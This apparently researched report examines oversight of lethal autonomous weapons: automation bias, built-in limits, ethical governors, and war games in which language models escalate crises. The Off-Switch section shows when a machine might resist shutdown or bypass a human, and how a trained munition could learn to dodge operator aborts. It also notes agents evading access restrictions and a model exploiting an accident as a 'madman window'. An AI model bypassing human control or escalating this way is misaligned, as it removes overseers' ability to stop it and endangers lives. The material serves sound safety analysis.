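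The expected number of wrong attacks is the number of targets the machine proposes, times the chance that the machine is wrong, times the chance that the person accepts the target *given that the machine is wrong*. Experiments that measure how often people misidentify ordinary pictures can provide the last term only if people's errors are independent of the machine's.

The supervisor's errors may not be independent of the machine's, partly because both rely on the same evidence. Suppose that in 300 of the 500 errors, the image is misleading or the database entry for the building is out of date. If the supervisor catches 80% of the other 200 errors but only 20% of these 300, 280 wrong attacks still go ahead.

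The person's errors can also become linked to the machine's because the person sees the machine's answer. Participants in Holbrook's first experiment were right 72% of the time on their own and gave way to the machine in 58% of disagreements. A supervisor who did the same would initially spot about 360 of the 500 errors but hold firm on only about 150.

| Supervisor | Errors caught | Wrong attacks left |
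|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 |
| Catches 80% of errors | 400 | 100 |
| Catches 80%, but only 20% of the 300 with misleading evidence | 220 | 280 |
| Right 72% of the time alone, gives way in 58% of disagreements | 150 | 350 |
| Usually defers, catches 20% | 100 | 400 |

The last two rows are based on two assumed answers and are not a forecast for any army. Holbrook's participants gave way somewhat less often when they had been right, so the fourth supervisor might do a little better.

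A supervisor can also reject good targets. If the one who catches 80% of the errors also rejects 10% of the 9,500 correct identifications, the result is 100 wrong attacks and 950 missed targets, more than twice as many mistakes as the machine would make alone. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes a similar result in five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock with software that compares faces. Accurate software improved people's performance, but people using it still did worse than the software alone. They overruled correct answers and let wrong ones through. Total accuracy is a poor measure of how well civilians are protected, though, because a missed tank counts the same as a destroyed bus. An army might reasonably accept many missed tanks to save one bus, depending on what the tanks would do next.

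Recent US Air Force experiments raise the question of whether a person can usefully check a machine that is better at the task. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in one experiment the best AI plans were 97% viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% for the human planners' options. These tests compared planners and did not measure supervision. A person may recognise a bad plan without being able to write a good one, and may have information the machine lacks, such as that a village has not been evacuated. In the example above, even a supervisor who is right 70% of the time would catch 350 of the 500 errors if their judgements were independent of the machine's.

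Checking also takes time. In an earlier test, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A person checking 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time before a possible fix, and at that rate 1,800 of the 6,000 would be invalid. A general involved in the tests said that people would still have to check the plans, but Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that catching subtle errors is harder and takes more expertise.

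### Remedies

A common suggestion is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this in every round and still deferred to the machine. A stricter rule would forbid an attack when the supervisor and the machine disagree, until someone obtains new information. If the supervisor is right 72% of the time and judges independently of the machine, this rule would cut the 500 wrong attacks to about 140, but it would also delay about 2,660 attacks on correct targets. That delay may be acceptable against parked vehicles but not against incoming missiles.

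Enforced delay has some support from research outside the military. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think analytically reduced their overreliance on AI when they planned healthy meals. Holbrook's team suggests making people deliberate before any advice appears, or showing advice only on request. The team tested neither measure in its drone task, where participants were unsure because they could not remember a symbol. Extra time would help a real operator more if it allowed another look at the target.

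Explanations of a machine's answers can help or harm human supervision. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the answers and verify them independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A box around a truck with the label "military vehicle" gives an operator very little to check. The original thermal image, its timestamp and a view from another angle would give them more.

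The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to comparable members of the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the label gave no information about the advice's accuracy in this task, because the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right. The result shows that cadets pay attention to such labels, which makes a misleading one dangerous. If engineers tested a munition only over desert, calling it "extensively tested" could lead an operator to trust it too much over a town.

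More accurate software may make its supervisors less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If an upgrade cut the machine's error rate from 5% to 2%, but the supervisor relaxed and caught 40% of errors instead of 80%, wrong attacks would rise from 100 to 120 per 10,000 recommendations. Armies could try to keep supervisors alert by planting known errors in exercises and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. This would also measure the catch rate of real crews on the system they use, which none of these experiments did.

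A second reviewer helps less when the image does not show the error. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of errors, the first reduces the 500 wrong attacks to 100 and the second reduces them to 20. But if 50 of those 100 errors are impossible to see in the image, the second reviewer can catch only 80% of the other 50, which leaves 60 wrong attacks. More may remain if the second reviewer knows that a colleague has approved the target and defers to that decision. A scout on the ground or a camera at another angle could reveal errors that a second person looking at the same screen would miss.

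## Technical limits built into the weapon

Technical limits are the last protection when reviewers, commanders and supervisors have all missed an error. Some, such as a timer that ends a mission after half an hour, are simple enough to test thoroughly. Others depend on software to recognise what is in front of the weapon, so they can't be more reliable than that software.

### Area, time, targets and number of attacks

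Suppose the commander's eight loitering munitions may attack only tanks, inside a box three kilometres wide, for half an hour, and no more than twice in total.

The area and time limits help mainly by reducing the number of civilians the munitions encounter. If four civilian vehicles an hour cross the permitted area, the munitions will encounter about two in half an hour and 36 in nine hours. If the software misidentifies 1% of such vehicles as tanks, the chance of at least one mistake rises from about 2% to about 30%. Doubling the length and width of the area quadruples its size and will usually bring in more traffic.

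A timer that shuts the weapon down after a set period is the easiest limit to test, because it needs no radio link, map or camera. Engineers can run it thousands of times in heat and cold, and cut the power to check that the munition still stops. But a half-hour limit may be too long if refugees enter the area where the weapon is operating after ten minutes.

To enforce the boundary, the munition has to measure both its own position and the target's, because from inside the box it can detect and attack a car outside it. Engineers can test this by flying the munition at the boundary from many directions while a colleague jams or fakes the satellite signals. Without those signals, a munition can estimate its position from its own turns and accelerations, but the error grows. If it grows by 20 metres a minute, it reaches 600 metres after half an hour. Engineers would then have to move the boundary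 in by 600 metres on every side, which shrinks the box from 3 kilometres wide to 1.8 and leaves 36% of its area. The munition could also compare the satellite position with its camera's view of the ground and not attack when they disagree. That would catch many false signals, but an enemy could then send false signals to prevent an attack.

A cap on the number of attacks limits how many strikes one fault can cause, though it doesn't make the first attack any more accurate. Munitions that share a cap have to keep a common count of their attacks. If eight munitions share a cap of two and jamming prevents them from communicating, each may attack because it has no record of the others' attacks. Engineers can avoid this by authorising only two of the munitions to attack before launch, but if those two crash, the other six are wasted. To test the cap, engineers can present the munitions with a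 third target while their radios are switched off.

In a network, the safest place to enforce the limits is the component that fires, because one drone may find a target and another fire at it. EJIL: Talk! points out that it is not always possible to determine in advance which components will work together.

A limit on target types is the hardest to test because it depends on the weapon recognising targets correctly. Recognition is more reliable for a military radar, which gives off a distinctive signal, than for a truck. A limit on target type alone would still allow an attack on a radar parked beside a school.

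### No learning during a mission

A ban on learning in flight keeps the software identical to the tested version. Engineers can store the neural network in memory that the flight computer can read but not change, and compare the program's hash before and after a test flight. The Congressional Research Service describes the US directive as requiring new testing when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. There would be no opportunity to retest a munition that changed itself in flight.

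A weapon's software can behave differently over time even if its neural network never changes. Suppose it keeps a map of places where it has seen tanks and treats other vehicles nearby as more likely to be military. After twenty minutes, it might attack a farmer's truck that it would have ignored at the start. Engineers can test for this by showing the system the same picture at the beginning and end of a long simulated mission. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS arguably covered such cases, because its limit on changing mission parameters included real-time learning only as an example.

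The ban has a military drawback, because munitions already in the air can't adapt if the enemy adopts new camouflage. The army has to update its munitions at base, but it can also test them there.

### Commands an enemy can't fake

Authentication lets a munition check that a command came from its own side. The control station and the munition share a secret key, which is a long random number. The station uses the key to calculate a short code from each command, and sends the command and the code together. The munition repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match. An enemy who changed "abort" to "attack" would have to guess the new code, and with a 128-bit code the chance of success is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. Each command also carries a number that goes up every time, so the munition can reject a genuine command that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

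Testers can send forged, altered and repeated commands and check that the munition ignores them all. In practice, the weak points are usually elsewhere. An enemy might extract the authentication key from a munition that crashed intact, so each munition should have its own key. Someone who breaks into the control station can send commands with valid codes. Authentication also doesn't establish whether an order is lawful.

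Abort commands need the same protection as attack commands. Without it, anyone with a transmitter could switch off the whole swarm.

### Remote abort and jamming

A remote abort works only if it arrives in time. A munition that starts its dive 1,000 metres from the target and flies at 50 metres a second takes 20 seconds to hit. If the operator needs six seconds to notice a mistake and the command takes another second to arrive, 13 seconds are left to turn away. If the dive starts from 300 metres, the munition hits after six seconds, before the abort arrives. A realistic test therefore has to measure the full delay between the image appearing on the operator's screen and the munition turning away, with a weak signal and a tired operator. The munition also needs somewhere safe to go after an abort, such as an empty field that the commander chose before launch.

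Remote abort requires a communications link, but one reason to build lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that they could operate where communications are poor or blocked. An enemy with a jammer can defeat a munition that stops when it loses its link, or remove human supervision from one that carries on.

Suppose an army launches 100 munitions that each find one target, and the enemy jams 70 of them. The software picks a wrong target 5% of the time. An operator with a working link stops 80% of those mistakes and never rejects a correct target. In 20 of the jammed flights, the operator approved or rejected the target before the link failed. A munition never attacks a rejected target.

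| When the link fails, the munition | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 28.5 | 0.3 |
| Attacks only a target the operator already approved | 47.5 | 0.5 |
| Carries on searching for targets | 95 | 3.0 |

Letting the munitions search without a link produces twice as many correct attacks as the middle option, but six times as many wrong ones. An army that is losing ground will be tempted to accept the extra wrong attacks. A reasonable compromise is to decide by location, letting munitions continue over open sea or an evacuated valley but requiring them to stop near a town.

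The December 2025 Geneva draft would have let armies choose between an operator's off switch and a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, so a munition with a timer and no radio would have complied. The US directive also leaves room for a munition to continue without a link, as long as it stays within the commander's time and area. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a Bundestag study for a member of parliament, lists effective ways to intervene among its criteria for human control, but treats weapons that have lost their data link as a special case. Lost links could become the norm if armies buy autonomous weapons mainly because of jamming.

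### Self-destruction and the mine standard

Self-destruction and self-deactivation don't need a communications link, so they are the obvious backup for a jammed munition. States have already agreed on failure limits for them in the 1996 rules on landmines, reprinted in GICHD's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a booklet from a demining centre in Geneva. The rules allow no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, such as those that aircraft scatter, to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs out. With both features, no more than 1 in 1,000 mines may still work after 120 days.

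An army that scatters 10,000 such mines may therefore leave up to 1,000 that haven't self-destructed after 30 days, and up to 10 that still work after 120. If self-destruction and the backup fail independently, and 10% of mines don't self-destruct, the backup may fail at most 1% of the time to meet the 120-day limit (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). Testing would then also take far fewer trials. About 30 without a failure support the 10% limit for self-destruction, and about 300 support the 1% limit for the backup, whereas testing the combined limit directly takes about 3,000. But if one mine in 200 has a faulty circuit board that disables both features, at least 50 of the 10,000 will still work after 120 days, five times the limit.

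Test-range results may not hold in war. The US General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, reported in 2002 that clearance crews in Kuwait had found far more unexploded American self-destructing mines from the 1991 Gulf War than the Pentagon's reliability figures implied.

The standard also has large gaps. Armies may lay other anti-personnel mines without these features if they fence, mark and guard the area. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need self-destruction or neutralisation only "to the extent feasible", with no maximum failure rate. States could postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years, and the Dutch Treaty Database records a declaration by Belarus under that clause in 2004. Most importantly, the standard does not protect people who step on a mine while it is still active.

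A similar rule for loitering munitions would need much shorter deadlines, because their missions last minutes or hours, and a maximum failure rate below 10%. If 1,000 munitions ended their missions over a city and 10% failed to self-destruct, 100 live warheads would remain there. Even a successful self-destruction could hurt people below, so disarming the fuse and landing would often be better. Still, a maximum failure rate is a useful model for a treaty because engineers can test whether a weapon meets it, unlike a requirement that safeguards be "appropriate".

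The 1996 rules on mines are stricter about traceability than the 2026 Geneva text. They require new mines to be marked with their country of origin, month and year of production, and serial or lot number, and they require armies to record how many mines they deliver remotely, where and when. Governments could not agree to keep a general provision on traceability in the 2026 text, although it covers far more complicated weapons.

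### Arkin's ethical governor

The limits described so far don't require software to apply the laws of war. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who thinks machines could behave better than soldiers, wanted to build those laws into the weapon. With money from the US Army Research Office, his laboratory wrote a prototype called the ethical governor. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out.

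Each rule in the governor is a logical statement with a label saying whether it forbids or requires an attack. For example, one prohibition applies if the system has identified a target *and* the target is close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them takes permission from two people. Rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor works through four steps:

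1. It turns sensor data and mission information into simple facts, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
2. It checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks the obligations. If no rule requires the attack, it also blocks it, so an attack has to be both permitted and required.
4. It estimates the damage for different weapons and release points, and blocks the attack if it can't find an acceptable combination.

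The damage check uses a table with five levels of military necessity. The robot may cause no collateral damage at level 1, a little at level 2, and a high amount at level 5. The developers invented these values for the demonstration. In a real weapon, whoever entered the level would largely decide how many civilians could die, and a commander who entered 5 for every target would remove most of the protection.

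The developers tried the prototype in a computer simulation of an armed drone and described two scenarios in detail. In one, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that would spare both buildings from a 500-pound bomb, although the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

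The second result exposes a weakness in the algorithm, which starts with the most effective weapon, looks for the least harmful release point, and moves on to a weaker weapon only if the harm is still unacceptable. The simulated bomb had a 90% chance of stopping the convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. The drone also carried four missiles, each with a 20% chance of success and a danger radius of 20 feet. Together, the missiles would have had about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) and might have spared the taxi. Because the bomb had already passed the harm test, the algorithm as described would not have checked them. Under the law on precautions, attackers should consider less harmful means when these are feasible, so a better version would compare all the weapons before choosing, which would be fairly easy to program.

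An operator can also overrule the governor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) discusses the consequences of such overrides and presents a second prototype, which advises operators about their responsibility before a mission. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that the system would send military lawyers a message to review later, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. That could deter a soldier who fears prosecution, but not one whose commanders approve of the crime. Arkin also said he didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use his design.

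### Why surrender is harder than the rule about it

The governor's tests provide very little evidence of how well a robot can recognise targets, because the developers assumed that it could identify them accurately and estimate its own uncertainty. They called this a major assumption. Arkin acknowledges that even people struggle to tell whether a target is legitimate in the confusion of battle, though he expects robots to do better eventually.

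Programming a weapon not to attack people who have surrendered is simple, but determining whether someone has surrendered is difficult. Surrender is an intention that people express in many ways, so it is harder to recognise than the shape of a tank. People may raise their hands, drop a rifle, wave a shirt or walk slowly towards the enemy. Someone with a broken arm can't raise both hands, and a drone's camera may show only the top of a helmet through smoke. Civilian status can be just as hard to recognise, since a farmer may carry a rifle and a fighter may wear ordinary clothes. Developers also have few recordings of real surrenders for training their systems, and actors on a test range may not behave like terrified people.

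Because surrender is rare compared with fighting, most of a drone's surrender reports can be wrong even if its software classifies most soldiers correctly. Suppose a drone encounters 10,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 100 are trying to surrender. Its software recognises 95% of the surrenders and wrongly reports surrender for 5% of the other soldiers. The drone would spare 95 of the 100, but also 495 soldiers who were still fighting, so 84% of its surrender reports would be wrong. An army would probably demand fewer false reports. If engineers cut the false-report rate to 0.5% and the software then recognised only 60% of surrenders, the drone would spare about 50 fighters by mistake and attack 40 soldiers who were trying to surrender.

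A high threshold of certainty, like the one in Arkin's design, helps only if the software estimates its certainty accurately. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting program that performed well until the air force gave it images from a different angle. It was then right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. A governor with an 80% threshold would have allowed many of its mistakes.

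### Recognition in strange or deceptive conditions

Image recognition has improved a great deal since that example. In *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues (2025) distorted pictures of ordinary objects in six ways designed to be unlike anything in the usual training data, for instance by covering parts of them with stickers or geometric shapes. The pictures were difficult for many current models, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. This is good evidence against the view that machines will always be worse than people in unfamiliar conditions. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because a small drone may not have the computing power to run the best models, and recognising ordinary objects doesn't require judging anyone's intentions. The distortions also didn't change in response to the models' answers, whereas an enemy would adapt its tricks.

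Experiments on deliberate deception have given mixed results. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2025) tested published methods of hiding or faking road signs against commercial cars. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most worked much less often than the original laboratory studies suggested, probably in part because many cars store a sign after detecting it once, so hiding it briefly isn't enough. Designers could similarly require a drone to obtain several consistent views of a target before attacking. This would help less against a disguise that looks the same in every view, such as a heater and a pipe on a farm truck.

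Drones that follow people can also be deceived. *FlyTrap* (Xie et al., 2026) used a pattern printed on an umbrella to draw consumer camera drones dangerously close to the person they were tracking. The drones were not weapons, and the researchers wanted to bring them closer rather than send them after someone else. But the experiment shows that deception can work outdoors on finished products, using something a person can carry.

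There is no published error rate for a current autonomous weapon operating among civilians and against an enemy trying to fool it. These experiments cannot supply one because they used different objects, cameras and opponents. In August the ICRC asked negotiators to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", which would at least oblige armies to look for such failures. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, repeats the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under such a ban, no autonomous weapon would need to recognise surrender before attacking a person, but the weapons still allowed could mistake a civilian truck for a tank.

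### Would a machine let people switch it off?

A remote abort also works only if the machine doesn't interfere with it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied when a machine would have a reason to interfere. A machine usually can't achieve its goal once it is off, so it may have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

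"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

Suppose a robot plans to attack a target that is a tank with probability 0.8 and otherwise a bus. Attacking a tank is worth +10 and attacking a bus is worth −20. Acting immediately is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, while switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human to decide and the human never makes a mistake, the human allows attacks on tanks and stops attacks on buses, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e.

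| Human error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 4 |
| 33.3% | 4.0 | 4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4 |

Waiting for human approval is better than acting alone only if the human is wrong less than a third of the time. The kind of error also matters. A supervisor who approves every attack is always right about tanks but always wrong about buses, so waiting is worth 4, the same as acting alone. In experiments, people often accept a machine's wrong answer, which makes them more like this supervisor.

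The robot's uncertainty matters just as much. If it calculates a 99.9% chance that the target is a tank, the expected value of acting is 9.97, compared with about 9.49 for waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time. The robot would do better to bypass the human unless the human's error rate were below about 0.2%. This is dangerous if the robot is overconfident, as the air force program was.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more general results. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the plan could turn out either good or bad. For a human who makes mistakes, they assume that the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

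Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the plan, and E[π′] measures how strongly that probability rises with the plan's value. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and when the human's decisions depend more on whether the plan is good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the method to other robot beliefs and other patterns of human error, including simple ones like the fixed rate in the table.

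Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because that would make it much less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their model covers only a single decision in which the human is the only source of information. If the robot could learn about the target in other ways, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself.

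Most weapon software is much simpler than this robot. A program that compares radar signals with a list doesn't choose whether to obey an abort command, so the usual threats to its off switch are jamming, a broken receiver and bad programming. But a munition trained by trial and error could develop a similar problem without planning to. Suppose developers reward it in simulation for every vehicle it destroys, and it loses a reward each time an operator aborts an attack. It might learn to approach from behind hills, where the radio signal is weak, because those attacks succeed more often. Developers could look for this by comparing its routes in simulations with and without an operator who aborts. They could also give it the same expected reward whether or not the operator aborts, which would remove the incentive to avoid the signal.

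General-purpose AI agents have sometimes acted outside their instructions, including by getting around restrictions on what they could access. This is evidence that a capable system can find ways past limits its designers thought were adequate. It has little bearing on a munition with a fixed image classifier and an autopilot, which can't write code or look for weaknesses in its own controls. It would be much more relevant if an army let a general-purpose model assign targets to hundreds of munitions, because each munition might stay within its permitted area while the model chose those areas.

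## Simulated crises: whether AI systems escalate conflict

An autonomous weapon can stay within every limit its engineers set and still help start a war, because those limits don't control how the other side reacts. Two large autonomous forces have never fought each other, so most of the evidence about this danger comes from games. In some, people command imaginary robot fleets. In others, language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) play national leaders.

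### How autonomy could start or widen a war

Machines may react to each other faster than commanders can intervene. The US think tank CNAS (2021) reports that some Chinese scholars expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to control, an idea some Americans call "hyperwar". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related fear of "flash wars".

If two warships' guns return fire within three seconds and a captain needs a minute to understand and stop the exchange, the guns can return fire 20 times before the captain intervenes. The fight grows or dies out depending on how much fire each gun returns. If each returns 1.5 times the fire it received, one burst becomes about 58 after ten replies. If each returns half, eight bursts lead to four, then two, then one. Navies could therefore program their guns to return less fire than they receive, so that such fights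 die out, but few captains would want a gun that did this during a real attack.

A government may also mistake an accidental attack for a deliberate one. Suppose that in a tense month it sees a 2% chance of a deliberate drone attack and a 0.5% chance of an accidental one. If a drone then sinks one of its patrol boats, the government should conclude that the attack was probably deliberate (2 / 2.5 = 80%). In a calm month, with a 0.1% chance of a deliberate attack and the same 0.5% chance of an accidental one, the sinking would probably be an accident. So accidents are most dangerous in a crisis, when rivals are likely to have the most weapons on alert.

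Leaders may take more risks when no soldiers are in danger, since lower expected losses shrink the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. But losing a machine provokes less anger than losing a crew. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

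But if attacking machines seems safe, governments may do it more often. Suppose an attack on a crewed ship leads to retaliation 50% of the time and an attack on an uncrewed one only 10% of the time. The chance of at least one retaliation would then be 65% for ten attacks on uncrewed ships (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 50% for a single attack on a crewed ship.

### RAND's war game with robot fleets

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report RAND published in 2020, describes a war game set in a future conflict in East Asia. Human players represented China, the United States and American allies, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems.

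An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan describes the moves in the game. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which the American side could not understand. After the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. Nobody had died, but the United States and Japan decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. After the game, the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

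RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. It argued that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in harm's way. The United States and Japan were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second, but the American and Japanese approach also let China choose when to escalate.

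Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. During one exercise, the American and Japanese ships had their missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched. This use of autonomy is worrying because it raises the risk of accidents to send a signal that may not impress the opponent. But we can't tell from one game how often any of this would happen, and other players might have let the cargo ship go.

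### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) replaced the human players with language models. Eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, in three scenarios.

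The researchers scored each action: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In the scenario without any initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes in about 7% of its actions.

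The share of violent actions is a better guide to the danger than the total score, which also rises when a model takes more actions. In the scenario without a conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 but took no violent actions. Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4, although nearly 3% of its actions were violent or nuclear. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions as Llama-2-Chat.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same crisis, in which an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players first set rules for a new AI weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

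GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions, respectively. Of the human teams that began with de-escalatory moves, 65% acted aggressively after the misfire, compared with 73% to 86% for the models, though the margins of error are wide. The models were also poor substitutes for particular people, since describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the models' actions.

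The researchers told some teams of human experts that the weapon was accurate and its crew well trained, and told others the opposite. Neither piece of information significantly changed the experts' choices, which is the most worrying result for weapon reviews. If real commanders behave the same way, careful testing will protect people only when someone turns the test results into binding limits.

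### Do newer models escalate less?

It is not clear that newer models escalate less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar escalation in 12 more recent models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

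At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Three moves reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, which a random accident in the program raised to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. A safety test without a deadline would have greatly underestimated how often it used them under time pressure.

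Like Lamparth and colleagues, Payne built accidents into the game. The program made 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions more extreme than the model had chosen, and told only the side that had acted. After one accident, GPT-5.2's written reasoning described a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now believe the model was unpredictable. GPT-5.2 treated the accident as an advantage to use, whereas a cautious leader might have tried to explain it.

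The scoring probably explains much of the nuclear use. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so conceding brought a player closer to defeat. The models may have used nuclear weapons simply because doing so helped them win.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint when they asked models for advice on single decisions. They tested eight models on 151 scenarios. In the half about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although some recommended threatening to use them in more than 20% of their answers. Repeated choices could explain part of the difference from Payne's results. His games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use per choice would lead to it in about 47% of games. The scoring and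 the way each side reacted to the other may account for the rest.

The advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. They recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. This gap could partly reflect real differences in the countries' policies.

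Small changes in a model's instructions can sharply change how often it escalates. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that a nuclear launch would guarantee victory with no retaliation. The experiment presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models had refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6, playing a side that was already winning, launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93%. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition. By contrast, models in Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions about international disputes.

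| Study | Players | Number of runs | Measure of escalation | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | People | One game | The players' moves | All players were human |
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 models | 10 per model and scenario | Points for each action | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 3 models | 80 per set-up | How often players chose each of 21 actions | 48 expert teams |
| Payne (2026) | 3 models | 21 games, 329 turns | Highest step reached on a ladder of 30 options | None |
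| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models | 5 per question, about 380,000 answers | Share of answers choosing nuclear threats or use | None |
| Touchent | 9 models | 30 per condition | Share of runs ending in a launch | None |

### What these games can show

The language models in these games acted as leaders or advisers, so the games reveal very little about a munition that matches radar signals against a list. The results are more relevant to a headquarters that asks a model what to do after a munition has hit the wrong ship. An officer would still make the decision, but people often follow a machine's advice, especially when they are unsure.

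Nobody can check the results against a real crisis that AI helped to run. Even crises run by humans provide little evidence. Payne points out that no great-power crisis has ended in nuclear use, which could mean that leaders are reliably cautious or that they have been lucky. The games can therefore show how a crisis might go wrong, but not how likely each outcome is.

Still, the instability is a strong argument against letting these models make such decisions alone. If a model chooses differently under a deadline, in another language or when asked the same question again, its average behaviour in a test is a poor guide to what it would do in a particular crisis.

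### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this principle in Lima in November 2024, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a political statement, with no inspections or penalties.

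The best-known argument for human control rests on a false alarm in 1983. A Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. A machine with authority to launch might have acted on it. One good decision doesn't prove that people usually judge such alarms correctly, but a mistaken launch would be so destructive that even an unreliable human check seems worth having.

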